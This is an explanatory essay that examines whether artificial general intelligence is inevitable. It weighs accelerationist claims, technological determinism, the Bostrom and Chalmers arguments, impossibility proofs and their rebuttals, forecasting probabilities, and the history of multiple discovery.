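# Is artificial general intelligence inevitable, and does believing so help bring it about?

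## What does it mean to call AGI inevitable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans in virtually every field. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are spending heavily on more capable systems, and many of the people who build, fund or fear those systems believe AGI will arrive whatever anyone does. Opponents reply that people make technologies and can choose not to. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because "AGI is inevitable" can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others.

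Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expressed the idea of inevitability in 2019 when he told the New York Times, "Technology happens because it is possible." He was deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The newsletter Obsolete quotes the remark as a Silicon Valley mantra and argues against it. Taken literally, it is false, since nobody has built most of the machines that physics permits. Altman also didn't act that summer as if technology happened on its own. In *The ChatGPT king isn't worried, but he knows you might be*, the reporter Metz recalled a dinner at which Altman showed him, on his phone, a contract he had spent months negotiating, under which Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Altman presumably meant, more loosely, that once a technology is feasible, somebody will want it enough to do the work.

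Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement among technologists that took shape online in 2022, goes further. Its members want technological progress, above all in AI, to go as fast as possible. The e/acc manifesto describes "technocapital", roughly markets and technology working together, as an engine that "cannot be stopped". The movement's best-known figure posted as Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum-computing engineer, according to Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought a similar outlook to a wider audience with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

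In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue from physics that matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture free energy and turn it into entropy. Life does this by replicating. Intelligence helps by spotting useful patterns, and capitalism, which they count as a form of intelligence, does the same for a whole civilization. They conclude that the universe favours futures with more and smarter minds. Even if every step is correct, a statistical tendency of matter in general gives little reason to expect one species on one planet to build one kind of machine, especially since most species that have evolved are extinct.

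It is also odd to ask people to help a process that is supposed to be unstoppable. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* recommends faith in the process and, in the same sentence, calls on people to accelerate it. Elsewhere the movement's stated aim is "to maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity", which makes sense only if the probability is below one. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the movement's popularity to a worry that public concern about the technology industry could put out "the light of tech itself". An accelerationist can answer that human choices affect how fast the process moves but not where it ends.

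Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, give roughly that answer in their October essay *The future of AI is already written*. Their company wants to automate all work, and the essay ends with a job advertisement. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but these "will only delay the inevitable". Citing past inventions and the economic pull of full automation, they claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now".

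### How much depends on the definition

Metz describes the AGI in the Microsoft contract as a machine that could do anything the human brain could do. Mint's *AI labs’ all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety* sets a lower bar, an AI that could replace more or less anyone with a desk job. Someone who doubts that a machine could ever feel pain or fall in love might reject Metz's version and still think Mint's is close to certain.

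The same thing happens with superintelligence. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of the company's Claude model. The proof had passed several computer-based checks, and independent mathematicians reportedly thought it almost certainly valid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. Two days later, Elon Musk wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'* reported. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote the same day that it was arriving. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said there was no risk of it coming, according to Common Dreams.

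If one superhuman feat in mathematics is enough, Musk is right and the argument about inevitability is over, because what was forecast has already happened. But a proof in number theory doesn't settle the question if the system must beat the best people in virtually every field, as in the definition that Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) attaches to Wang's remarks. Wang himself said that specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation were still missing. Forecasts of superintelligence are also very hard to prove wrong because, as Donovan (2025) complained in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, nobody knows how to measure it.

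### The versions of the claim

Fixing the definition still leaves open when AGI is supposed to come, on what condition, and who would be unable to prevent it.

| Version | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually | Someone will build AGI at some time | A demonstration that AGI is impossible, or humanity's permanent loss of the means to build it |
| Soon | Someone will build AGI by a stated date | The date passes and no system meets the stated definition |
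| Conditional | Someone will build AGI if research and development continue | Generations of well-funded work stall short of AGI |
| Unconditional | Someone will build AGI whatever people choose to do | People who could build AGI decide against it, and the decision lasts |
| Single-actor | No one company or state can prevent AGI by abstaining | One company or state drops out, and nobody else finishes the work |
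| Collective | All the relevant companies and states together could not prevent AGI | They agree to stop, and the agreement holds while AGI is within reach |

The claim that AGI will arrive eventually is the safest and least informative version, because no amount of waiting can disprove it. Barnett and his co-founders rely on this when they concede that people can delay a technology but deny that they can forgo it. By their reasoning, a ban that held for a century would only be a long delay, though people who lived and died under it might reasonably say it had worked. A claim that AGI will arrive soon can be proved wrong, provided the forecaster names a date and a test.

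Speakers easily slip from "if research continues" to "since research will continue", which turns a conditional claim into an unconditional one without an argument for it. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*, Altman said that a bigger technological wave than any before would come "unless the world gets destroyed". He was talking about technology at large rather than AGI, but the only exception he allowed was a catastrophe, and he didn't mention a decision to hold back.

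The unconditional claim depends on both the conditional claim, that continued research would produce AGI, and the claim that nobody can stop the research, which amounts to the collective claim. Technical progress, such as a run of impressive models, is evidence only for the conditional claim. It doesn't show whether governments could halt the research if they tried.

People usually defend the second support with evidence about single actors. According to Mint, the companies and countries in the race are all convinced that others would press ahead if they themselves paused. People inside the laboratories reason that someone else would build AGI less responsibly, according to Obsolete. In Washington, the familiar argument is that China will build it if the United States does not. Even if all of this is true, it shows only that no single company or state can prevent AGI by abstaining, not that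 they could not prevent it together. When a crowd at a football match is standing, no single spectator can restore everyone's view by sitting down, but the whole crowd can. The inference is sound only in the other direction: if all the actors together could not stop AGI, no single one could.

The Mechanize essay moves within a few paragraphs from a claim about a single company to a claim about humanity, using "we" for both. At the start, "we" are the company's founders, whose only real choice is to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. That claim is plausible for a small start-up. By the fourth paragraph, "we" are humanity, whose choices make no difference either. Barnett and colleagues offer separate evidence for this larger claim, from failed attempts at prohibition, and it has to rest on that evidence alone.

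Another swap replaces the invention of a new technology with the spread of an existing one. *AI-pilling for Fun and Profit*, a critical essay, quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, as writing that technology has "a clear, inevitable trajectory: mass diffusion in great roiling waves". Diffusion means the spread of something already invented. Flint tools and language models may both have spread widely, but neither case shows that a technology nobody has invented yet must appear.

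### Technological determinism

The general theory behind calling AGI inevitable is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. This view is much older than AI. Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill, society with the industrial capitalist, and many later discussions start from that sentence.

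The American economist Robert Heilbroner took up technological determinism in a 1967 essay, "Do Machines Make History?". He thought that technologies come in a rough sequence, and gave as evidence that different people often make the same invention at about the same time, that no invention leaps far ahead of existing knowledge, and that people can often predict what comes next. But he thought determinism applied only to a period when capitalism had released the forces of technical change and the institutions that might guide them were still rudimentary. It would no longer apply if those institutions became stronger.

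The French sociologist Jacques Ellul was bleaker. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he wrote about "technique", his term for all the methods people adopt because they are the most efficient, in offices and courts as much as in factories. Once efficiency is the standard, he argued, people no longer choose between methods but merely record which is most efficient. Although this sounds like the unconditional claim, Ellul added a condition in a foreword for American readers. He wrote that events would go as he described if people gave up their responsibility for values and never considered making a stand.

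The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He took seriously the feeling that technology is out of control, but in that book and in later work he looked for its source in human conduct. He argued that people sleepwalk through large technical changes and afterwards mistake the result for fate.

Most historians and sociologists of technology now reject determinism, usually on the grounds that close study of a technology keeps revealing choices. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) gives the household refrigerator as an example. Refrigerators could have run on natural gas, but they run on electric motors because electric power companies had influence over consumers decades ago. The column's conclusion that "nothing is historically necessary" goes further than this example supports, since households got refrigerators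 anyway. The example is evidence against the idea that a technology can take only one form, but much weaker evidence against the claim that somebody will build the technology. Similarly, evidence that companies and governments can decide what kind of AI gets priority, and who owns it, is not yet evidence that they can do without AGI altogether.

A more recent critic, boyd (2024), reduces determinism to the form "if x, then y" in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*. In her view, enthusiasts who say that AI will end drudgery make the same mistake as opponents who say that it will destroy democracy. She proposes thinking in probabilities instead, with interventions making some futures more likely and others less so. An 80% chance of AGI on the present course would be a claim of that sort. It is a strong claim, but unlike a claim of inevitability, it is compatible with the probability changing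 if people act differently.

### True beliefs and self-fulfilling ones

Ellul's foreword and Winner's account of sleepwalkers both suggest that believing in fate could help produce that fate. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that becomes true only because people act on it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, who named the idea in 1948, gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors expect it to.

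A belief can also be influential while being true for independent reasons. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2045 even if nobody thought it inevitable, but investors' confidence brings it forward to 2035. The belief has then changed when AGI arrives, and possibly who owns it, without making itself true. MIT Technology Review overlooked this distinction when it warned that if everyone thinks technological trends are inescapable, "they probably will become so". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, invokes the same mechanism for a different belief, calling the conviction that AI must end in doom "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He presumably means that it is false as things stand but liable to become true if enough people hold it.

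### A dissent from inside the industry

The people building AI do not agree about inevitability either, as Wang's post of 22 November 2026 shows. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put Wang in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in June 2025 and told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight", according to Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity*. Wang began his post with "Superintelligence is arriving" and predicted that models would automate AI research and become clearly superhuman at improving themselves. But he also criticized his peers' "lazy thinking" in assuming that superintelligence is "inevitable and the only problem to solve is how to do it safely", when he believed much more was at stake (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*).

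Reporters read this in two ways. Common Dreams reported that Wang urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. The New Indian Express, in *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control*, took him to mean that the transfer of decision-making power to AI is not inevitable. His sentence permits both readings because he combines the two assumptions without saying which one is lazy. A second post on 23 November, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, partly settles the question: "What I *am* saying is this path is not inevitable." The path is most likely the "default path" of his first post, on which companies let AI improve itself without limit and society hands over control. That reading at least avoids a contradiction with his earlier announcement of superintelligence. He also praised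 Zuckerberg's call for all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to customers rather than to self-improving AI, which would make little sense if the companies together could not change course.

Neither post proposes that Meta stop. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed this at once and offered the alternative he thought Wang had left out, which was to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international. Fithian could propose this while accepting all the single-actor claims in the debate, but not while accepting the collective one.

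## If AGI is possible, is it certain to be built in time?

The usual argument that someone will build AGI eventually starts from the human brain. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human brains are physical systems and are generally intelligent, so general intelligence is physically possible.
2. Machines can in principle do whatever brains do.
3. Research on intelligent machines will continue.
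4. Therefore someone will eventually build AGI.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. People can search for something that exists and never find it. The argument also needs the assumption that people who keep looking long enough will find whatever is possible.

### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity*. He suggested that humanity will obtain all the "important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease". He counts a technology as possible if physical laws and material constraints allow it.

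Bostrom argues that decisions about research affect when each capability arrives but not, in the long run, which ones do. If funders neglect a capability, people may still reach it by an indirect route, or better instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, writing a program that could beat good chess players once took a laboratory, but a student can do it now.

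He names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop some technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. He offers no proof of the conjecture and allows that someone might find it plausible without thinking it strictly true.

The condition concerns science and technology as a whole, not AI research in particular. If governments banned work on AGI for good while chemistry, medicine and ordinary computing carried on, the condition would still hold and the conjecture would still predict AGI. A ban that lasted forever would therefore prove the conjecture wrong. This makes the conjecture stronger than the conditional claim, which is only that AGI will arrive if people keep working towards it.

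Bostrom was also more cautious than some who repeat him, because his conjecture covers only important and basic capabilities. *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, extends it to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, including countless trivial ones that nobody will ever bother to develop. AGI would surely count as important and basic, so anyone who doubts that Bostrom's version applies to it has to argue that it is too hard to build or that people will hold back from building it.

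### Chalmers and his defeaters

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) allowed for failure in his prediction: "There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters)." He defined AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, judged by its behaviour, and "before long" as within centuries. This prediction was the first step in his argument that AI would lead to superintelligence.

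Chalmers gave two arguments for it. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would count as AI. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do. Chalmers replied that AI need not be a conventional computer. If brains use unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a machine that uses them too. John Searle objected that a simulated brain might have no mind. He may be right, but a mindless system that could do everything a mind does would still meet a definition of AGI based on what it can do. Chalmers took most seriously the objection that something nonphysical might help to control behaviour. He thought there was little evidence for this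 but didn't regard the matter as settled.

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. He acknowledged a weakness in this argument, which is that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so they would find that it had arisen on their planet however unlikely that was. Although the human brain is excellent evidence that general intelligence is possible, it is therefore rather poor evidence that general intelligence is easy to produce.

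Chalmers used "defeater" to mean anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He listed disasters (such as nuclear war), resource shortages, disinclination (people losing interest in building AI), and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. He thought disinclination and active prevention were the most likely, but he doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely.

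When Chalmers presented the argument in a talk in 2009, a writer on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he refused to define AI and that "absent defeaters" meant only that AI will come unless something gets in the way. Chalmers addresses most of this in the published paper, where he defines AI and says that a defeater is not just anything that prevents the outcome, since that would make the claim almost empty. The claim is false if people have the capacity, desire and freedom to build AI and still fail.

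Chalmers admitted in a footnote that the line between lacking a capacity and being unable to use it is blurred. If AGI turned out to need more energy than humanity can ever produce, a defender could say that people had the capacity but lacked the resources, so the claim would still hold, while a critic could say just as fairly that they never had the capacity. Prinz (2013), commenting on the paper, concluded that superintelligence on Chalmers's argument was "likely, but not quite inevitable", and that its likelihood depended on how likely the defeaters were.

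### How small yearly chances add up

Suppose that in every year that begins without AGI, there is a 2% chance that somebody will build it. The chance of going 50 years without AGI is then 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the chance of AGI within 50 years is about 64%. Within 200 years it is about 98%, and it keeps rising towards 100% over longer periods.

Now suppose the chance starts at 2% but shrinks by 5% each year, so that it is 1.9% in the second year. The total chance of success never exceeds about 33%, however long research continues. This is because the yearly chances add up to only 40 percentage points, even over infinitely many years, and the total chance cannot be larger than their sum.

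A defeater can also limit the cumulative chance of AGI, even if the yearly chance of success stays the same. The last column of the table assumes a constant 2% yearly chance of AGI and, in each year without it, a 0.5% chance of an event that permanently ends the research.

| Time allowed | Constant 2% a year | 2% at first, shrinking by 5% a year | Constant 2%, with a 0.5% yearly chance of a permanent stop |
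|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 64% | 31% | 58% |
| 100 years | 87% | 33% | 74% |
| 200 years | 98% | 33% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 33% | 80% |

If nothing can end the research, the total chance of AGI arriving approaches 100% only when the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit. Even then, AGI could take an extremely long time to arrive. If the chance is 2% in the first year, half of 2% in the second, a third of 2% in the third and so on, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, but the chance that it has arrived would take more than 600 trillion years to reach 50%.

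The yearly chance of building AGI would stay constant if researchers always had new ideas as promising as their previous ones, and if past failures were no evidence of how hard the problem is. Cheaper computers or a larger workforce could raise it. It would fall if researchers tried the best ideas first, if each advance cost more than the one before while budgets stayed flat, or if investors lost patience.

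The yearly chance of building AGI can also shrink when nothing changes in the laboratories, because each year of failure is some evidence that AGI is beyond human reach. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AGI is beyond reach and that it is within reach, with a 4% chance of success each year. The chance in the first year is then 2%. After 50 years of failure, this person's belief that AGI is within reach should have dropped from 50% to about 11%, and the yearly chance to less than 0.5%. Judged from the start, the total chance of success can never pass 50%, however many years are allowed, because the person gave a 50% chance to AGI being beyond reach. Chalmers similarly wrote that the failure of so many reasonable-looking predictions in the history of AI should change people's beliefs in significant ways.

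Doubt about whether people can ever build AGI limits how confident anyone can be that they will. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is permanently out of reach can't give more than a 90% chance that it will ever be built. How large that doubt should be depends on the arguments that AGI is impossible or hopelessly difficult.

### A proof that learning to be human is too hard

The most ambitious of these arguments is a mathematical proof. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, which a machine could in principle do. They argue that nobody could create such a machine in practice by training it on data, because the task is intractable. This means that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could solve large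 cases in a practical amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can collect examples of how people behave in different situations, free of error and bias, and can use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The target is low, too. The finished program, *A*, only has to choose a behaviour that a person might show slightly more often than a random guess would. In symbols, for a situation *s* drawn from the data,

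Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of those that people might show in situation *s*, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The last term is the margin over guessing. It may shrink as *n*, the length of the situation's description, grows, but not too fast. The training method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

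The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which earlier work had shown to be intractable. It consists of pairs, each made up of a string of bits and one further bit, the answer. Either some short, fast program gets the answer right every time, or no short program does noticeably better than flipping a coin. The task is to find out which.
2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
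3. Feed that method the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each answer as a behaviour.
4. If a perfect program exists, the method will produce a program that beats the coin. If none exists, it can't. Testing what it produces on fresh pairs therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
5. No fast way of solving Perfect-vs-Chance exists, so Dr. Ingenia's fast method can't exist either.

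The last step depends on assumptions about hard problems that nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system created in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that it is false to call AGI inevitable in the foreseeable future. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported that there would never be enough computing power to reach human-level AGI through machine learning, and that van Rooij called it impossible. In the paper, van Rooij and colleagues describe it as possible in principle but infeasible in practice.

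Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the third step. Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from data about people, but the proof assumes that it will also work on data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and the photographs people look at have regularities. A method could be very good at learning human behaviour and still be useless on the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result.

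Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known test of image recognition. Every step still works, so the proof would show that no computer could feasibly learn to label those photographs, but computers have been doing it well since 2012. It would also show that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Van Rooij and colleagues established that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists have known in substance since the 1980s. That doesn't show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn.

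A defender of the proof might point out that people can carry out algorithms whose results nobody could learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this rescues the proof. People have small working memories and do long calculations on paper, and learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If someone removes those steps on purpose, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason, as when a machine has to predict a coded message without the secret key. The defender would also have to allow for a learning method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first mastered ImageNet had a bias that suited photographs, but nobody knows whether there is one that suits human thought.

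This reply seems to refute the proof, but it doesn't show that learning to behave like a person is feasible. Guerzhoy acknowledges this, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) returns to evolution. He argues that if the Earth is a physical system, a physical process has already produced creatures with human-level language. Anyone who thinks producing them is computationally intractable must accept either that computer scientists are wrong about hard problems or that something astronomically unlikely happened here. He finds the first easier to believe. This is a good reply to anyone who says no physical process could produce human-level intelligence in a reasonable time. It has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, who were writing about learning from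 examples of behaviour. Evolution didn't work that way, and it took billions of years across a whole planet.

### Are brains too complex to copy?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, give a different reason for thinking AGI is impossible. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport 2023) summarizes their argument. They argue that engineering human-level intelligence would require emulating the brain in software, which takes a mathematical model that can predict what the brain will do. They say nobody can make such a model because the brain is a complex system, whose behaviour depends on its long history, and averages over past data lose essential information.

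Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, thinks the argument confuses the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems well enough with the claim that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the second. They compare their result with the proof that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but they give no such proof themselves. Their evidence is that present methods fail and that eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, ruled out the revolution in mathematics that would be needed. Rapaport points out that people eventually invented calculus, which their hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined.

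He also denies that AGI needs an exact model of the brain. People get by with very incomplete models of the world. They crash cars and miss puns, and a machine that also made mistakes could still fall within the range of human intelligence. The machine doesn't have to work as a brain does, either. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough, when a rocket would do.

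Rapaport shows that they haven't proved AGI impossible. The rocket comparison benefits from hindsight, however, because rockets are already known to work. Nobody knows whether there is a workable design for AGI or how long it would take to invent one. If AGI depends on mathematics that nobody has discovered, it could take centuries, even though no law of logic or physics rules it out.

### "Impossible" and "not by this method"

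Many well-known objections to AGI apply only to the way companies are now trying to build it. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues that deep neural networks, the basis of nearly all current AI, are poor candidates for producing AGI. If he is right, companies may waste a lot of money and forecasts that AGI will come soon will probably be wrong, but some other kind of machine could still succeed. Chalmers listed several routes to AGI, including machine learning, simulating a brain neuron by neuron, and evolving populations of AI systems.

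Guerzhoy (2026) sorts objections to language models, the systems behind chatbots, by how much they rule out. Some critics hold that human-level language isn't a matter of computation, that no computer could produce it, or that any computer would take impossibly long to do so. If any of them is right, no ordinary computer will ever be an AGI, however people program it. Other critics say only that language models lack the internal capacity for the job, or that they couldn't learn it from any realistic amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the arguments, including some that sound more sweeping, amount to this last objection, about learning. He includes the argument by Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, that human-level language requires a model of how the world works. A large enough network could in principle contain such a model, so the doubt is whether it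 can learn one from text.

The van Rooij proof is also one of the narrower objections, although van Rooij and colleagues say it shows that creating human-like cognition is intractable in general. Even without the flaw Guerzhoy found, the proof would cover only learning from samples of behaviour, and would not rule out simulating a brain from scans of its neurons.

The failure of one method is still some evidence that the next will fail too. If neural networks stall, as several earlier approaches did, it becomes more likely that AGI is harder than people thought, and estimates of the yearly chance of building it should fall a little. A century of well-funded methods that all stalled would be strong evidence against the conditional claim.

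### Rising capabilities and expert forecasts

Progress so far is a reason to put the yearly chance of AGI being built higher than Chalmers would have in 2010, and to give less weight to the possibility that machine learning is a dead end. Chalmers wrote that year that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Two years later neural networks made their breakthrough on ImageNet. By 2024 even Sublime, who has doubts about neural networks, acknowledged that AI was outperforming people at tasks that had seemed beyond it a decade earlier. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early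 version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. Sixteen hours is close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

It is harder to say how far away AGI still is, because a system can be superhuman at one task and poor at another. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that if a system is scored by a weighted average over a list of tasks, and a critic may choose the weights, the lowest average the critic can produce is the system's score on its worst task, since all the weight can go there. The paper concludes that nobody can coherently call a system an AGI without saying which tasks count and for how much. The theorem alone supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because a system that passed every task on the list would pass under any weighting. But whether a system with serious weaknesses is an AGI does depend on the weights, and people can disagree about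 those for years.

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with good forecasting records, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most members of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In 2010 Chalmers had put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". The two figures use different definitions, so the gap between them doesn't reliably show how much opinion has changed.

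An 80% chance is high for something that nobody has built and that people can't agree how to recognize. Governments and companies prepare for events much less likely than that. But it still leaves a one in five chance that the panel will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which is too high to call that outcome inevitable. Not all of that 20% counts against AGI arriving eventually, because some of it covers AGI after 2100, and some may cover a future in which AGI exists but the panel still disagrees about the definition.

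We can also learn little from the forecast about what happens after 2100, so two experts could give the same answer to the survey and still disagree about whether AGI is bound to come. A constant chance of about 2.2% a year from 2026 gives 80% by 2100 and about 98% by 2200, which makes AGI nearly certain in the long run. An annual chance that starts at 8% and shrinks by 5% a year also gives about 80% by 2100, but the total never reaches 81%, so if the work hasn't succeeded by 2100, it almost certainly never will.

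A forecast also doesn't separate what people will do from what they could do. Someone may be 95% sure that a neighbour will drive to work tomorrow and still think the neighbour has a choice. An expert who believes that governments could stop AGI but won't try would give a high probability. So would an expert who believes that governments would fail if they tried, but only this second expert accepts the collective claim.

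## Does the history of invention show that technologies arrive regardless of who invents them?

Many people who think AGI is inevitable point to the history of invention. People have repeatedly made the same discovery or invention independently, which sociologists call multiple discovery. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, so biology would have had the theory even if Darwin had died on his voyage. Those who think AGI is inevitable generalize from such cases, arguing that once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, somebody will take the next step, and it hardly matters who.

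### The catalogues of multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", an article listing 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They took the cases from histories of science and technology and mostly accepted the historians' judgement about which ones qualified. They left out the circulation of the blood, because Andrea Cesalpino and William Harvey had contributed such different amounts to it, but they kept the telescope and the steamboat, whose inventors were still in dispute. They also counted discoveries made decades apart, such as Gregor Mendel's results on heredity, which he presented in 1865 and three botanists found again in 1900.

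Most entries on the list are scientific findings, such as the discovery of Neptune. Only 13 belong to its closing group of practical mechanical inventions, such as the sewing machine and the typewriter, although a few other devices, including the telephone, appear elsewhere. Unlike Neptune, a machine exists only if somebody wants it enough to build it. Still, the psychologist Dean Simonton, who pooled this list with others to get 1,546 cases, thought that technology looked more determined than mathematics or the physical sciences. Kevin Kelly, the first executive editor of Wired, reports this in his 2010 book *What Technology Wants*.

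In 1961 Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who named the self-fulfilling prophecy, proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unpublished, and other scientists later made them again. Merton had an inventory of more than 260 cases of multiple discovery, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Multiple Discovery in Science*. In his view, the discoveries that need a special explanation are those made only once, and often the explanation is that other people were close behind and gave up when they heard the news.

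Surveys suggest that scientists are often beaten to a discovery. In 1974 Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. Kelly reports that 46% said once or twice and 16% said three times or more. The figures for 203 British high-energy physicists were similar. But if every solitary discovery counts as a multiple that others didn't have time to complete, it is hard to see what evidence could count against Merton's claim.

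### Mechanize's cases

Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in support of their view that people discover the "tech tree" and do not design it. The tech tree, a term from strategy games, is the structure in which each invention makes others possible. Their modern cases are these:

- In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. They dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passed an electric current through it.
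- Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April.
- On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention still in progress, for a nearly identical design.

Barnett and colleagues say the patent office recorded Bell's application fifth that day and Gray's thirty-ninth, while Kelly says Gray applied three hours before Bell. The argument doesn't depend on who was first.

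In all three cases the inventors had a lot in common. Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry, knew that cheap aluminium would be valuable, and were working soon after electric generators had made large currents affordable. Whittle and von Ohain lived in countries that were rearming. It isn't surprising that people with the same knowledge and the same reasons to use it often invent the same thing. If either Hall or Héroult had taken up another career, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But we could conclude very little from the existence of two inventors if nobody had wanted aluminium, or if every government had banned the process.

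In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argues that multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one scientist, are evidence that scientists who work far apart are responding to the same social and intellectual forces. Those forces include what a society needs and rewards, and people can change both.

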